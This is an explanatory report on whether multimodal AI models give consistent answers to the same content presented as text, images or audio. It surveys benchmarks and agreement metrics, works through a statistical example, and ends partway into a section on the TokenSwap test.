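# Do multimodal AI models hold consistent beliefs across text, image and audio?

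## What it would mean for a multimodal model to hold one belief

A multimodal AI model takes in more than one form of information, usually text and images and sometimes speech and other sounds. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite a set of mathematical word problems both as typed text and as pictures of that text. The model solved 79.4% of the problems as typed text and 50.5% as pictures. The comparison covered only problems whose wording the model had transcribed correctly from the picture.

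A modality is the form in which information enters or leaves a model, and only the modality changed between those two tests. A person who can solve a problem on a printed sheet can nearly always solve it from a photograph of the sheet, so people say what someone knows without adding how the question was presented. It is an open question whether we can describe what multimodal models know in the same way. This matters wherever someone tests a model in one modality and relies on it in another.

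*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book on vision-language models, describes an ideal in which images, captions and sounds are projections of one underlying state of the world, and the model reasons over a shared hidden representation of that state. If a real model worked this way, the modality would affect its answers only where a picture or recording had lost some of the content. How close a model comes to this ideal depends partly on how its developers put it together.

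### How the models are built

Developers build most multimodal models by joining parts they trained separately, which *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes as the dominant design. A vision encoder cuts an image into small squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises it. An audio encoder does the same for short slices of sound. A connector, often a single matrix multiplication or a very small network, converts these vectors into the format that a language model uses for tokens, which are words and pieces of words.

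The central language model, called the language backbone, then receives one long sequence in which some positions come from words and others from pixels or sound. Each layer of the backbone computes a vector at every position, called the hidden state, and passes information from earlier positions to later ones. The model picks the next word of its answer from the hidden state at the last position. A vision-language model takes in text and images this way and answers in text. An omni model also handles audio.

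The parts differ greatly in size. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the largest Gemma 4 model has about 31 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, and its vision encoder has another 550 million. The two smallest models in the family also have an audio encoder of 305 million parameters. Google DeepMind kept these encoders frozen while it trained the backbone. The backbone presumably stores most of such a model's information about the world, but it can work only with what the encoder passes on. If the encoder loses a minus sign, the backbone cannot recover it by reasoning.

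Some models need additional components to produce speech or images. Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a backbone called the Thinker, which writes text, and a second network called the Talker, which turns the Thinker's text and internal representations into speech. Unified models, which both understand and generate images, vary more in design. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes their general structure as an encoder, a backbone and a decoder that maps the result back into an image. *Omni-Diffusion-Distill* (2026) describes some designs that generate an image token by token with the same network that writes the text. Others use diffusion, which starts from noise and removes it in steps, either inside that network or in a separate decoder. With a separate decoder, a picture and a sentence about the same thing come partly from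 different parameters, so a mismatch between them can arise even after the backbone's processing.

A multimodal model can be built by attaching encoders to a finished language model, which is convenient because the expensive part already exists, or by training on text and images together from the first step. These approaches are usually called late and early fusion, but papers define the terms differently. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) defines them by where the modalities meet in the network, either at the input (early) or only after a separate encoder has processed the image (late). *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) defines them by when images are introduced during training.

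Neither approach is clearly better. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models from scratch and found no inherent advantage in a separate encoder; the models without one reached similar performance with fewer parameters. Liew and colleagues held the amount of data fixed and found that mixing images in from the start protects performance on text, while adding them late favours vision. As models grow, the loss in text performance from adding images late stays about the same, but the gain in vision shrinks with the square root of model size, so a model four times as large keeps only half the gain.

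Liew and colleagues' estimate of how much plain text helps a model predict image captions bears more directly on belief. They estimated that a token of plain text contributes as much as 0.013 of a caption token, so it would take about 77 tokens of plain text to match one caption token. For predicting web pages that interleave text and pictures, plain text was worth at least as much as the pages themselves. These figures come from a model of 300 million parameters and measure prediction error rather than the transfer of facts. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a model can use whatever it learned from text when it processes an image.

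A model called "native" was also not necessarily trained on all its modalities together from the start. The Qwen Team calls Qwen3.5-Omni natively omnimodal, but its backbone started from the parameters of an existing model, Qwen3.5. The team kept the backbone fixed while fitting the encoders to it, then trained all the parts together on roughly 4 trillion tokens of text, audio, images and video. The team reports that "a substantial gap" in quality between answers to spoken and typed questions remained even after further specialised training. It therefore added a stage that uses the model's own answer to a typed question as the target for its answer when the same question is spoken.

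The cleanest case of joint training is a model with no encoders, such as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which Google DeepMind trained from scratch on raw image patches and 40-millisecond slices of sound. Text, images and audio could in principle mix from its first layer, but Harwath and colleagues found that they mostly don't mix in the first 12 of its 48 layers. In those layers, the representation of a speech clip hardly changed when the researchers swapped the text and image beside it. When they ran each modality through those layers in isolation and merged them afterwards, accuracy on questions that need both picture and sound stayed near its usual 40.4%. When they merged the modalities at much later layers, accuracy fell to the 25% expected from guessing. Inkling-Small, an encoder-free model from the company Thinking Machines, also kept its accuracy when the modalities were merged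 as late as about layer 12, but lost some when they were merged later. In both models, the early layers had in effect become encoders.

### What counts as a belief

In this report, a model's "belief" is a stable tendency to answer and act as if a claim were true, however the question is put. This implies nothing about consciousness. The definition is deliberately minimal so that researchers can test it without access to a model's internals, on closed commercial models as well as open ones. It also matches what users rely on. A pharmacist who checks a model's knowledge of dosages by typing questions, and then gives it photographs of labels, is relying on the model to treat the same claims as true in both formats.

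Philosophers have asked for more. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four standards that something inside a language model should meet before anyone calls it belief-like:

- Accuracy: it should mostly mark true claims as true, on subjects where the model ought to know.
- Coherence: it should respect logic and survive rephrasing, so that "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" get the same verdict.
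- Uniformity: the same method of reading it should work for cities, numbers and any other subject.
- Use: the model should draw on it when it produces an answer, so that altering it alters the answer in the expected way.

All four criteria come in degrees, as they do for people. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote about text, but coherence extends to other modalities almost unchanged, because a picture of a sentence is a kind of rephrasing. Uniformity would then be demanding, requiring the model to represent a claim's truth in the same way whether it reads, sees or hears the claim. Herrmann and Levinstein point to weak evidence against uniformity even within text, where the pattern that separates true from false statements about cities seems to differ between positive and negative phrasings.

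They also show why no single standard is enough. Earlier researchers had trained a probe, a small separate classifier that reads a model's hidden states, to tell true sentences from false ones. Its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probe had detected something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences.

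Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs. Economists draw out a person's beliefs with bets, and a language model has no use for the winnings. More recent evidence is kinder to behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 different prompts to each model about every case in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision. The researchers then tried to account for all 16 responses with one hidden number per case, z, between 0 and 1, which they read as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision their formula is

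logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z)

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds, β is positive, and each prompt has its own α and β. In words, the stronger the belief, the more likely the "yes", though prompts may differ in where they set the bar.

Smolin and Wilder then inferred z from some of the responses and predicted the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Predictions for weak models were much less accurate. A single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive value of the full set in the best models, and noticeably less in weak ones. So one answer is a noisy measure of a belief, and the amount of noise depends on the model. Smolin and Wilder used only text. A multimodal version of their test would check whether a z inferred from typed questions also predicts the responses to pictures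 and speech.

One objection is that an answer is not a belief. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes a strong form of this objection, arguing that because training teaches a language model to predict tokens, any beliefs it has are about which tokens tend to occur together. Adding images does not obviously help, since a sceptic can call image patches another kind of token.

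Herrmann and Levinstein reply that one version of this argument confuses a system's goal with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in many matters. A model trained to predict text might likewise come to track the truth because doing so improves its predictions. This reply seems right, but it only removes a reason for thinking that models cannot have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that it leaves open whether any particular model has them.

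A simpler form of the objection is a bigger problem for actual experiments. Many tests ask the model to choose a letter from A to D, and if a model keeps choosing B whatever B stands for, its choice is not evidence of a belief about the picture. Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, moved the answer texts to different letters and found that three omni models varied widely in how much they followed the text and how much they stuck to the letter.

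The working sense of belief handles this because it requires a pattern across many ways of asking, not just one answer. A fixed preference for option B breaks that pattern as soon as someone shuffles the options. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their predictions and still deny that "belief" is the right word. For most practical purposes the choice of word matters little, since users need to know whether the pattern holds when the modality changes.

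### Three ways to fall short of one belief

The simplest failure is cross-modal inconsistency, where a model gives different answers to the same content in two modalities. Cho and Park score each question 1 if the chosen options differ and 0 if they match, regardless of which answer is correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer to the typed question and to the picture is therefore consistent, and if it keeps doing so, it has one false belief. Van Sprang and colleagues likewise set aside questions that a model fails in every form, which they count as inability.

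An input can also conflict with a prior, meaning what the model expects before it sees the image or hears the sound. Suppose a photograph shows a zebra without stripes and the model reports stripes. The content was presented only once, and the error is in how the model weighed the photograph against its training. *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which vision-language models failed to recognise changes to popular images. The wording of the question matters a lot in such tests, because "What do zebras look like?" and "What does this zebra look like?" have different right answers.

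Finally, a model can fail to express in one modality what it learned in another. Aerni and colleagues call this modal aphasia. Their leading example is ChatGPT-5, which drew famous movie posters from memory far more accurately than it described them. The test supplies no poster, so misreading one cannot explain the gap. Aerni and colleagues would expect this gap in models assembled from separate parts, since independently trained encoders are unlikely to learn exactly the same concepts. They find it surprising in unified models, whose developers train the image and language components together.

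One wrong answer doesn't establish any of these failures. If a model sees a picture of a word problem and answers 42 instead of 48, it may have misread a digit, been unable to solve the problem in any form, or skipped a step it would normally work through. It may even have found the solution but written it in a format that the scoring program couldn't parse, which van Sprang and colleagues treat as an error. Chance also affects answers, because models usually pick their words partly at random. In a test that used only text, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case, and about half of the variation in the resulting probabilities depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to write.

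Each diagnosis therefore needs a comparison. To call the 42 a cross-modal inconsistency, a researcher needs the model's answer to the typed problem and an estimate of how often that answer changes when the typed problem is repeated. To attribute the error to a prior, the researcher needs to know what the model would say with no image and whether it can see the detail it got wrong. A fact counts as locked in one modality only if tests show that the model can use it there.

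## Writing matched questions and scoring agreement

To test whether a model answers consistently across modalities, a researcher presents the same claims in two or more modalities, with the same instructions and answer options, and counts how often the answers match. The researcher also repeats questions within a single modality to see how much the answers vary when the modality stays the same.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Consistency in Multimodal Large Language Models*, wrote the target as an equation. Let M be the model, d some content in one modality, q a question about it, and K a converter that moves the content into another modality. The model is consistent if, for every d and q,

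M(d, q) = M(K(d), q)

K is the hardest part to get right, because the equation is a fair test only if K preserves everything the model needs to answer q. What the model needs depends on q. A transcript of an angry voicemail is enough to answer "What time is the meeting?" but may not be enough to answer "How did the caller feel?"

### Choosing the claims

A matched question must have the same right answer in every modality. *Lost in Translation* (2023) limits its comparison to such tasks. Judgements of quality often don't meet this condition. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly had one group of people read pairs of AI replies and another hear the same words in synthetic speech. The groups preferred the same reply for 53 of 100 prompts, about what chance would give. Average ratings within each group were fairly reliable, so noise among raters probably doesn't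 fully explain the difference. Neither group was wrong, because a reply can read well but sound tedious. A test of belief needs claims like "the white bishop can capture a black pawn", which are true or false however they reach the model.

The claims should also be moderately hard. A model that gets everything right in both modalities necessarily agrees with itself, and researchers learn little from one that guesses. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) therefore tuned the wrong options in *SEAM*'s multiple-choice questions to keep accuracy away from both extremes.

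A model that saw a published test as text during training has an unfair advantage on the typed version. Van Sprang and colleagues avoided this by generating 150 new algebra puzzles, which no existing model could have seen.

A model that answers "true" to every claim will agree with itself perfectly. Using equal numbers of true and false claims exposes this, because the model's accuracy will be 50%. Pairing each claim with its negation is better, because it shows whether the model is responding to the content of each claim.

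### Three ways to match the content

The simplest way to turn a written question into an image is to render its text as a picture. This works for almost any written question, and both versions contain the same words. Researchers can check that the model read the picture by asking it to transcribe the text. For their set of matched questions, REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests), van Sprang and colleagues used black type on a white background and left out questions that had more than 800 characters or contained mathematical typesetting code. Their transcription check required every letter and digit to be correct.

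Rendered text can show whether a model's answer changes when the same words are presented as an image instead of as text. Because the image contains only words, it can't show whether the model understands a scene the same way it understands a description. Tang and colleagues object that such tests mainly measure symbol recognition. The transcription check largely meets that objection, since a model that has copied out the whole question has recognised the symbols. But they are right that a picture of a sentence doesn't use the strengths of pictures, such as showing where things are.

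Their alternative is to use fields that already have both a written notation and a standard picture. They chose four:

- Chess, with a board diagram and a line of characters called FEN that lists the pieces row by row.
- Chemistry, with a structural diagram and a SMILES string, which spells out a molecule's atoms and bonds.
- Music, with a staff and ABC notation, which writes notes as letters.
- Graph theory, with a drawing of dots and lines and a table of 0s and 1s that records which dots are connected.

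Software converts one form into the other, so the researchers could produce 3,200 questions without describing any picture by hand. The pairs test whether a model gives the same answer from a board diagram as from FEN, which writes the position as a string of symbols. The two forms contain nearly the same information. For example, only FEN records whether each side may still castle.

A bigger concern is that the written notation may itself be hard for a model. Tang and colleagues found that language models often cut SMILES strings into chemically meaningless tokens. If a model does better with the diagram, the cause may be this notation rather than text in general. In a smaller chess test, van Sprang and colleagues avoided FEN by listing the pieces in words, such as "e5 pawn". They presented each position as this list, as a clean diagram and as a photograph of a real board, and asked yes-or-no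 questions about it. A difference between a model's answers for the diagram and the photograph can't come from the written notation.

Everyday objects and events have no such notation, so the third method uses natural examples of the same thing. *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) matched a recording of a dog barking with a photograph of a dog and the words "dog barking". Of the three methods, this is the closest to ordinary use and the only one that works for sounds other than speech or music, but it is the worst at keeping content equal. The photograph may show the breed and the weather, while the recording gives the rhythm of the bark. The question must therefore be only about what all the versions share, and even then one version may be more ambiguous than another.

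The best check on natural counterparts is to give people the same questions. Human accuracy in Wang and colleagues' test ranged from 86.4% to 95.6% depending on the combination of modalities, so some combinations were a little harder even for people. Cho and Park, who drew their questions from this test, accept that the questions a model answers inconsistently may simply be harder or more ambiguous.

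These methods therefore suit different conclusions. Disagreement on rendered text is the strongest evidence of inconsistent beliefs, because the words are identical and the researcher has checked that the model can read them. Agreement is stronger evidence of a shared belief when it holds across natural counterparts, which have little in common on the surface. A researcher arguing for a shared belief should look for agreement on both kinds of material.

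### Keeping everything else the same

Cho and Park used the same question, the same four options and the same option letters for the audio and image versions, changing only the words that referred to the recording or the picture. Van Sprang and colleagues likewise replaced "Solve the following question" with "Solve the question in the image" and did not change the rest of the instruction.

Matched questions can differ in less obvious ways. One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks shows coloured circles joined by arrows and asks which colour a player reaches after a given number of steps. The typed version lists the arrows. If the list followed the path, the last line could reveal the answer, so the researchers shuffled the list. They also put the question inside the image, so that the image version involved no typed text. Van Sprang and colleagues treated a picture with typed text as a third, "mixed"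 format.

Researchers should give the model each version in a separate session, as *Lost in Translation* recommends, so that it can't copy its earlier answer. They must also decide whether the model may reason in writing before it answers. Zhang and colleagues forbade this because writing out the reasoning turns the problem back into text, while Van Sprang and colleagues encouraged it in every format. Either choice is defensible as long as the same rule applies to every modality.

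### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is how often a model changes its answer when a researcher repeats the same question in one modality. Without measuring it, the researcher can't tell how much of the disagreement between text and image answers is due to the images.

Part of the variation is deliberate, because a setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely token, but *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this as deterministic only "theoretically". In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with identical prompts at temperature zero, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in about 9%. Those figures count any change in wording, and many such changes don't affect the final answer. But *PromptResponse*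 (2026) reports a test of five language models on eight tasks in which accuracy also varied by up to 15% between runs, despite settings meant to remove randomness.

Cho and Park avoided random sampling by taking whichever of the four answer letters the model scored highest before it wrote anything. This gives one definite answer per question but rules out written reasoning. Studies that sample answers have to measure how often the model's answer changes when the same question is repeated in the same format.

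A little algebra shows how to use it. Suppose that for some true-or-false claim, a model answers "true" with probability t when it reads the claim and v when it sees it. Two typed runs disagree with probability 2t(1 − t), and two image runs with probability 2v(1 − v). A typed run and an image run disagree with probability t(1 − v) + v(1 − t). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

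(t − v)²

This is zero exactly when the modality makes no difference. A model that answers "true" 70% of the time in both modalities will disagree with itself on 42% of text-image pairs, but also on 42% of text-text pairs, so there is no cross-modal effect. By the same algebra, a careful test needs a noise floor for each modality. Many tests have none, and a floor for text alone will be misleading if the model's answers to images are more erratic.

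Exact repeats are a lenient comparison, because turning text into an image changes the input and repeating it does not. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, small changes to the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's share of distinct outputs from 24% to 57%, with the temperature kept at zero. It is therefore worth rewording the typed questions as well. If rewording changes as many answers as switching to images does, the model's beliefs are unstable in general, not just across modalities. Van Sprang and colleagues made a similar comparison for images in REST+, an extension of REST, by rendering each question as ten images that varied in font, resolution and colour.

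### Three measures from REST

Van Sprang and colleagues score their results in three ways. The render-equivalence rate (RER) is the share of all questions that get the same answer in every modality, right or wrong:

RER = questions with the same answer in all modalities ÷ all questions

The cross-modality failure rate (CFR) looks only at questions that the model gets right at least once, and gives the share that it gets wrong in some other modality:

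CFR = questions right in some but not all modalities ÷ questions right in at least one

Max modal coverage (MMC) is the share of questions that the model gets right at least once:

MMC = questions right in at least one modality ÷ all questions

The RER comes closest to the working sense of belief, because it counts a model that is consistently wrong as consistent. The CFR is more practical and measures how much of a model's demonstrated ability depends on the format. It leaves out any question the model never gets right, even if the model gives a different wrong answer in each format. The two measures can therefore diverge on hard questions.

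MMC needs the most care because lucky guesses inflate it, making a model seem to know more than it does. A model that guesses independently among four options in three formats will get 58% of questions right in at least one format. On one multiple-choice set in REST, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, a small vision-language model, scored between 25% and 30% in each format, close to the 25% expected from guessing, yet its MMC was 68.7%. Open-ended questions largely avoid the problem, and van Sprang and colleagues used them for their main comparison of MMC.

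The number of versions of each question also affects the scores. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 97% of the time, independently on each presentation. Three answers would all match on about 91% of questions, but eleven would all match on only about 72%. An RER for three formats therefore isn't comparable with one for a typed question and ten pictures, even for the same model and questions.

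### Why accuracy cannot stand in for agreement

Many tests report only accuracy in each modality. Wang and colleagues, for example, judge consistency by how much accuracy varies between combinations of modalities. A large difference proves disagreement, since a model can't get more questions right in one modality while giving the same answers in both. But a small difference is only weak evidence of agreement. On the algebra puzzles in REST, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 48.0% of them as text and 48.7% as images, yet it gave the same answer in all three formats only 24.7% of the time.

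Agreement can also be high when accuracy is poor, because a model can give the same wrong answer to both versions of a question. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images, answered 40% of one set of mathematical reasoning problems correctly as text and 36% as images. Its text and image answers matched 92% of the time, though on a sample of only 50 problems.

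### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A researcher gives a model 200 true-or-false claims, each once as text and once as an image, with these results:

| | Image right | Image wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text right** | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| **Text wrong** | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| **Total** | 168 | 32 | 200 |

Accuracy is 90% for text and 84% for images. Of the 200 claims, the model got 160 right in both modalities and 12 wrong in both. Each question has only two possible answers, so two wrong answers to the same claim must match. The model therefore gave matching answers on 172 claims, a render-equivalence rate of 86%. It got 188 claims right in at least one modality, which makes coverage 94%. It got 28 of those wrong in the other modality, so the cross-modality failure rate is 28/188, or 14.9%.

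The researcher could not have worked this out from the two accuracies alone. Agreement would have been 94% if the model had also got every claim it got wrong as text wrong as an image, and 74% if the errors had never overlapped.

To judge whether 86% is high, the researcher needs to know what chance would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, who compared the errors of people and image classifiers, give the agreement expected if errors are independent. For accuracies p₁ and p₂ it is

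p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 0.90 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.772

or 77.2%. (With four options, two wrong answers often differ, so the figure is lower. For two modalities with the same accuracy p, Tang and colleagues' description gives p² + (1 − p)²/3.) Beating this baseline is only weak evidence of a shared belief, because some claims are harder than others for almost any system. Geirhos and colleagues found that separate neural networks with different designs made many of their errors on the same images.

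The other reference point is the noise floor, the rate at which the model changes its answer when a claim is repeated in the same modality. The model changes its answer on 10 of the repeated typed claims, or 5%, so two typed runs agree 95% of the time. The 86% agreement between text and images is about halfway between that and the agreement expected from independent errors. If the noise floor for images is also 5%, the change of modality accounts for 9 of the 14 percentage points of disagreement. If the image floor is 15%, the average of the two floors is 10%, and the change of modality accounts for only 4 points.

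Researchers often summarise agreement beyond chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Here κ = (0.86 − 0.772)/(1 − 0.772) = 0.39, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means perfect agreement. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa as the fraction of answers in the second set that are copied from the first, assuming the rest are drawn independently from the same mix of right and wrong answers.

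That reading requires equal accuracies, and kappa is misleading when they differ or approach 100%. A model that scores 100% on text and 90% on images is consistent on 90% of claims, yet its kappa is 0. Klein and colleagues also show that kappa is noisy, with 95% confidence intervals still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials in their simulations. With the 200 claims here, the interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.6. They recommend bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples of the same size from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score for each. A researcher should also bootstrap the raw agreement and report it beside kappa and both accuracies.

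A last question is whether the model really does better with text, or whether the 6-point gap in accuracy is luck. McNemar's test answers this using only the 28 claims that the model got right in one modality and wrong in the other. If neither modality had an advantage, those claims should split about evenly, but 20 favoured text and 8 favoured images. The test statistic is

(20 − 8)² ÷ (20 + 8) = 5.14

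which is above the usual threshold of 3.84. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time, or nearly 4% by the exact version of the test, so the advantage for text is probably real. The test detects only a lopsided split, however. If the 28 claims had divided 14 and 14, the statistic would have been zero, although the model would have contradicted itself just as often.

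## Comparing answers to text and to images

In REST, whose results were published in December 2025, van Sprang and colleagues tested 15 models in three formats: typed, pictured and mixed. The most consistent models gave the same answer to the typed and pictured versions of a question about nine times in ten, while the least consistent hardly ever did.

Averaged over four sets of questions, agreement ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 90.3%, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the best of the models with publicly released parameters, 84.7%. Even GPT-5-mini failed in at least one format on 8.7% of the questions it solved in another.

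These scores cover only questions that the model transcribed without error. Including the other questions lowers each model's agreement by at most 1.6 percentage points, so transcription errors explain very little of the disagreement when the text is in clean black type.

Agreement depended heavily on the kind of question:

| Agreement across three formats | Exam questions (MMLU) | School science (ARC) | Word problems (GSM-Symbolic) | New algebra puzzles |
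|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8% | 93.3% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 92.2% | 92.6% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83.3% | 92.9% | 93.4% | 69.1% |
| Mistral-Small | 75.8% | 88.8% | 88.5% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 74.9% | 87.6% | 41.4% | 13.3% |

The school science set comes closest to testing plain factual claims. In one question, the model has to pick the correct statement about matter from options that include "Air is a mixture of gases" and "Ice is a mixture of gases". All five models in the table gave consistent answers on at least 87% of this set. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's consistency fell sharply only on problems that need several steps of working.

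Part of that contrast comes from the format of the answers. Two wrong answers often match by chance on a four-option question but rarely on an algebra puzzle. The pattern also makes sense if recalling a fact takes one step and solving a puzzle takes many, since each step can go differently from one run to the next.

Whether 90.7% is a good score depends on the noise floor, which REST doesn't have because Van Sprang and colleagues asked each question only once per format. They set the temperature to zero where they could, but GPT-5-mini doesn't allow it. In the previous section's example, a model that strayed from its usual answer only 3% of the time scored just 91%, so GPT-5-mini could have got its score even if the format made no difference. Random variation doesn't explain Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's result, because it would not produce a 29-point difference in accuracy between typed word problems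 and those shown as images.

### Do models do better with text?

Across REST, models answered questions correctly more often as text than as images. GPT-4o-mini got 84.4% of the exam questions right as text and 77.0% as images. Earlier exposure to the published questions could explain the gap, but van Sprang and colleagues concluded from their new algebra puzzles that models inherently do better with text.

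Their numbers don't clearly support that conclusion. On the new puzzles, nine of the 15 models did better with text and six did better with pictures. Phi-4 had been 22 points better with text on the published word problems, but on the new puzzles it solved 13.3% as text and 17.3% as pictures. With only 150 puzzles, many of these differences could be due to chance. Some models, such as Google's Gemma 3, still did much better with text on the new puzzles, so earlier exposure can't be the whole explanation, though it may account for part of the advantage on older tests.

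In *VISTA-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a larger and more consistent advantage for text. They compared 1,500 questions given as typed text with the same questions rendered as images. A third were text-only exam questions, and the rest asked about a photograph or diagram, which the model received in both versions. Across 18 models, rendering the question as an image lowered accuracy by an average of 15.2 points on the text-only questions and 10.5 points on the others.

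Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra image helps the model work out the meaning of a question it has read badly. A simpler explanation is that the two groups contain different kinds of questions. Many of the questions with images ask about something visible, such as an object's colour, and need little knowledge. On the knowledge questions alone, GPT-5.2 lost 12.8 points with an extra image and 13.0 without one. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 10.7 and 10.2. The extra image doesn't seem to have helped either model.

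VISTA-Bench also kept the code and mathematical notation that REST left out, and it didn't exclude questions that a model had misread. To measure the effect of misreading, Liu and colleagues had a separate text-recognition program, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, read the rendered questions and pass them to the models as typed text. This cut Qwen3-VL-8B's performance gap from 6.8 points to 3.1, and InternVL3.5-8B's from 9.1 to 2.4. More than half of the gap in these two models came from misreading. Some of the remaining gap may come from the program's own mistakes.

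### Changing how the text looks

For REST+, van Sprang and colleagues used 1,085 of the exam questions. They made ten pictures of each question, nine combining three fonts with three resolutions and one using coloured type. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer to the typed question and all ten pictures only 67.6% of the time. InternVL3-14B had the highest score, 72.1%.

GPT-5-mini's 67.6% on REST+ is not directly comparable with its 90.7% on REST. REST+ contains only exam questions, on which GPT-5-mini had scored 85.8% in REST, and it requires eleven answers to match instead of three. Random variation large enough to explain the 85.8% would have cut agreement over eleven answers to about 57%. GPT-5-mini scored higher than that, so the drop alone is not evidence that appearance affects its answers.

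Agreement was lower at lower image resolutions. Counting all questions, including those the models mistranscribed, GPT-5-mini's agreement was 83.6% at 200 dots per inch, 82.7% at 100 and 71.5% at 50. Claude Haiku 4.5's agreement fell from 76.3% at the highest resolution to 53.6% at the lowest. Its rate of perfect transcription also fell, from 94.3% to 57.4%, so it was probably just failing to read small, blurry type.

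In REST+, most models' accuracy varied by no more than two points between fonts. Liu and colleagues tried a more extreme font that imitates brush handwriting, and it raised the performance gap of GLM-4.1V-9B from 3.1 points to 9.2. In REST+, most models did better with coloured type than with black, and red or yellow type improved several models' accuracy by more than 5% in relative terms. Colour adds nothing to the meaning of an exam question, so it should not affect a model that has a settled answer.

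### Diagrams instead of words

Agreement is much lower when the image is a diagram of the content. In August 2025, Tang and colleagues reported results for 21 models on SEAM, a test that compares models' answers to written notation with their answers to standard diagrams. The questions include finding a legal chess move, counting the carbon atoms in a molecule, and counting the routes between two points in a network. The most consistent model was again GPT-5-mini, which chose the same option for the notation and the diagram on 63.0% of questions. GPT-5 scored 62.7%, Claude Opus 4.1 57.5%, and the lowest-scoring model, Llama 3.2 11B, 28.7%.

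Most of this agreement would occur by chance. GPT-5-mini answered 78.7% of the questions correctly from notation and 65.3% from diagrams. If its errors in the two forms were unrelated, its answers would still match on about 54% of questions. The shared content therefore accounts for only nine percentage points of the agreement.

When Tang and colleagues gave several GPT and Claude models the written notation, each pairing of a GPT model with a Claude model chose the same answer on 64% to 75% of questions. None of these models agreed with itself that often across notation and diagrams. On average, GPT-5's answers about a chess position or a molecule given as text matched Claude's answers to the same text more often than they matched GPT-5's own answers to the picture.

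Tang and colleagues report agreement only for the four fields combined, but their accuracy figures for each field set an upper limit on agreement in that field. GPT-5, for example, answered 80.6% of the music questions correctly when the notes were given as letters and 34.3% when they were shown on a staff. Its answers must therefore have differed on at least 46.3% of the questions and agreed on at most 53.7%.

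| | GPT-5, notation / diagram | Highest possible agreement | Claude Opus 4.1, notation / diagram | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 71.0% / 74.6% | 96.4% | 80.6% / 71.8% | 91.2% |
| Chemistry | 91.0% / 75.8% | 84.8% | 94.5% / 85.1% | 90.6% |
| Music | 80.6% / 34.3% | 53.7% | 58.1% / 34.8% | 76.7% |
| Graph theory | 79.1% / 68.4% | 89.3% | 97.4% / 39.4% | 42.0% |

Neither GPT-5 nor Claude Opus 4.1 did worse with pictures on every task. GPT-5 did slightly better with chess diagrams than with chess notation, while Claude Opus 4.1 correctly answered nearly every graph question from a table of connections but fewer than half from a drawing.

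Much of this must be misreading. SEAM has no equivalent of REST's transcription check, and Tang and colleagues found that models often reported nonexistent lines when the boundary between two image patches fell near a crossing. A model that misreads a network but reasons correctly about what it sees hasn't meaningfully contradicted itself. SEAM is good evidence that users can't substitute a diagram for its notation, but weaker evidence that the model believes different things about the same network.

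Models mostly followed the notation when given both the notation and the diagram. With both, GPT-5 gave the same answer as it did with the notation alone on 87.6% of questions, and the same answer as with the diagram alone on 65.7%.

### Replacing words with pictures of things

In *TokenSwap*, published in July, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) tried an approach closer to ordinary language. They replaced some of the words in exam questions with generated pictures of what the words named, leaving the rest as text. A question about drawing aces from a deck of cards might contain a picture of cards in the middle of the sentence. The test has 1,516 questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each.

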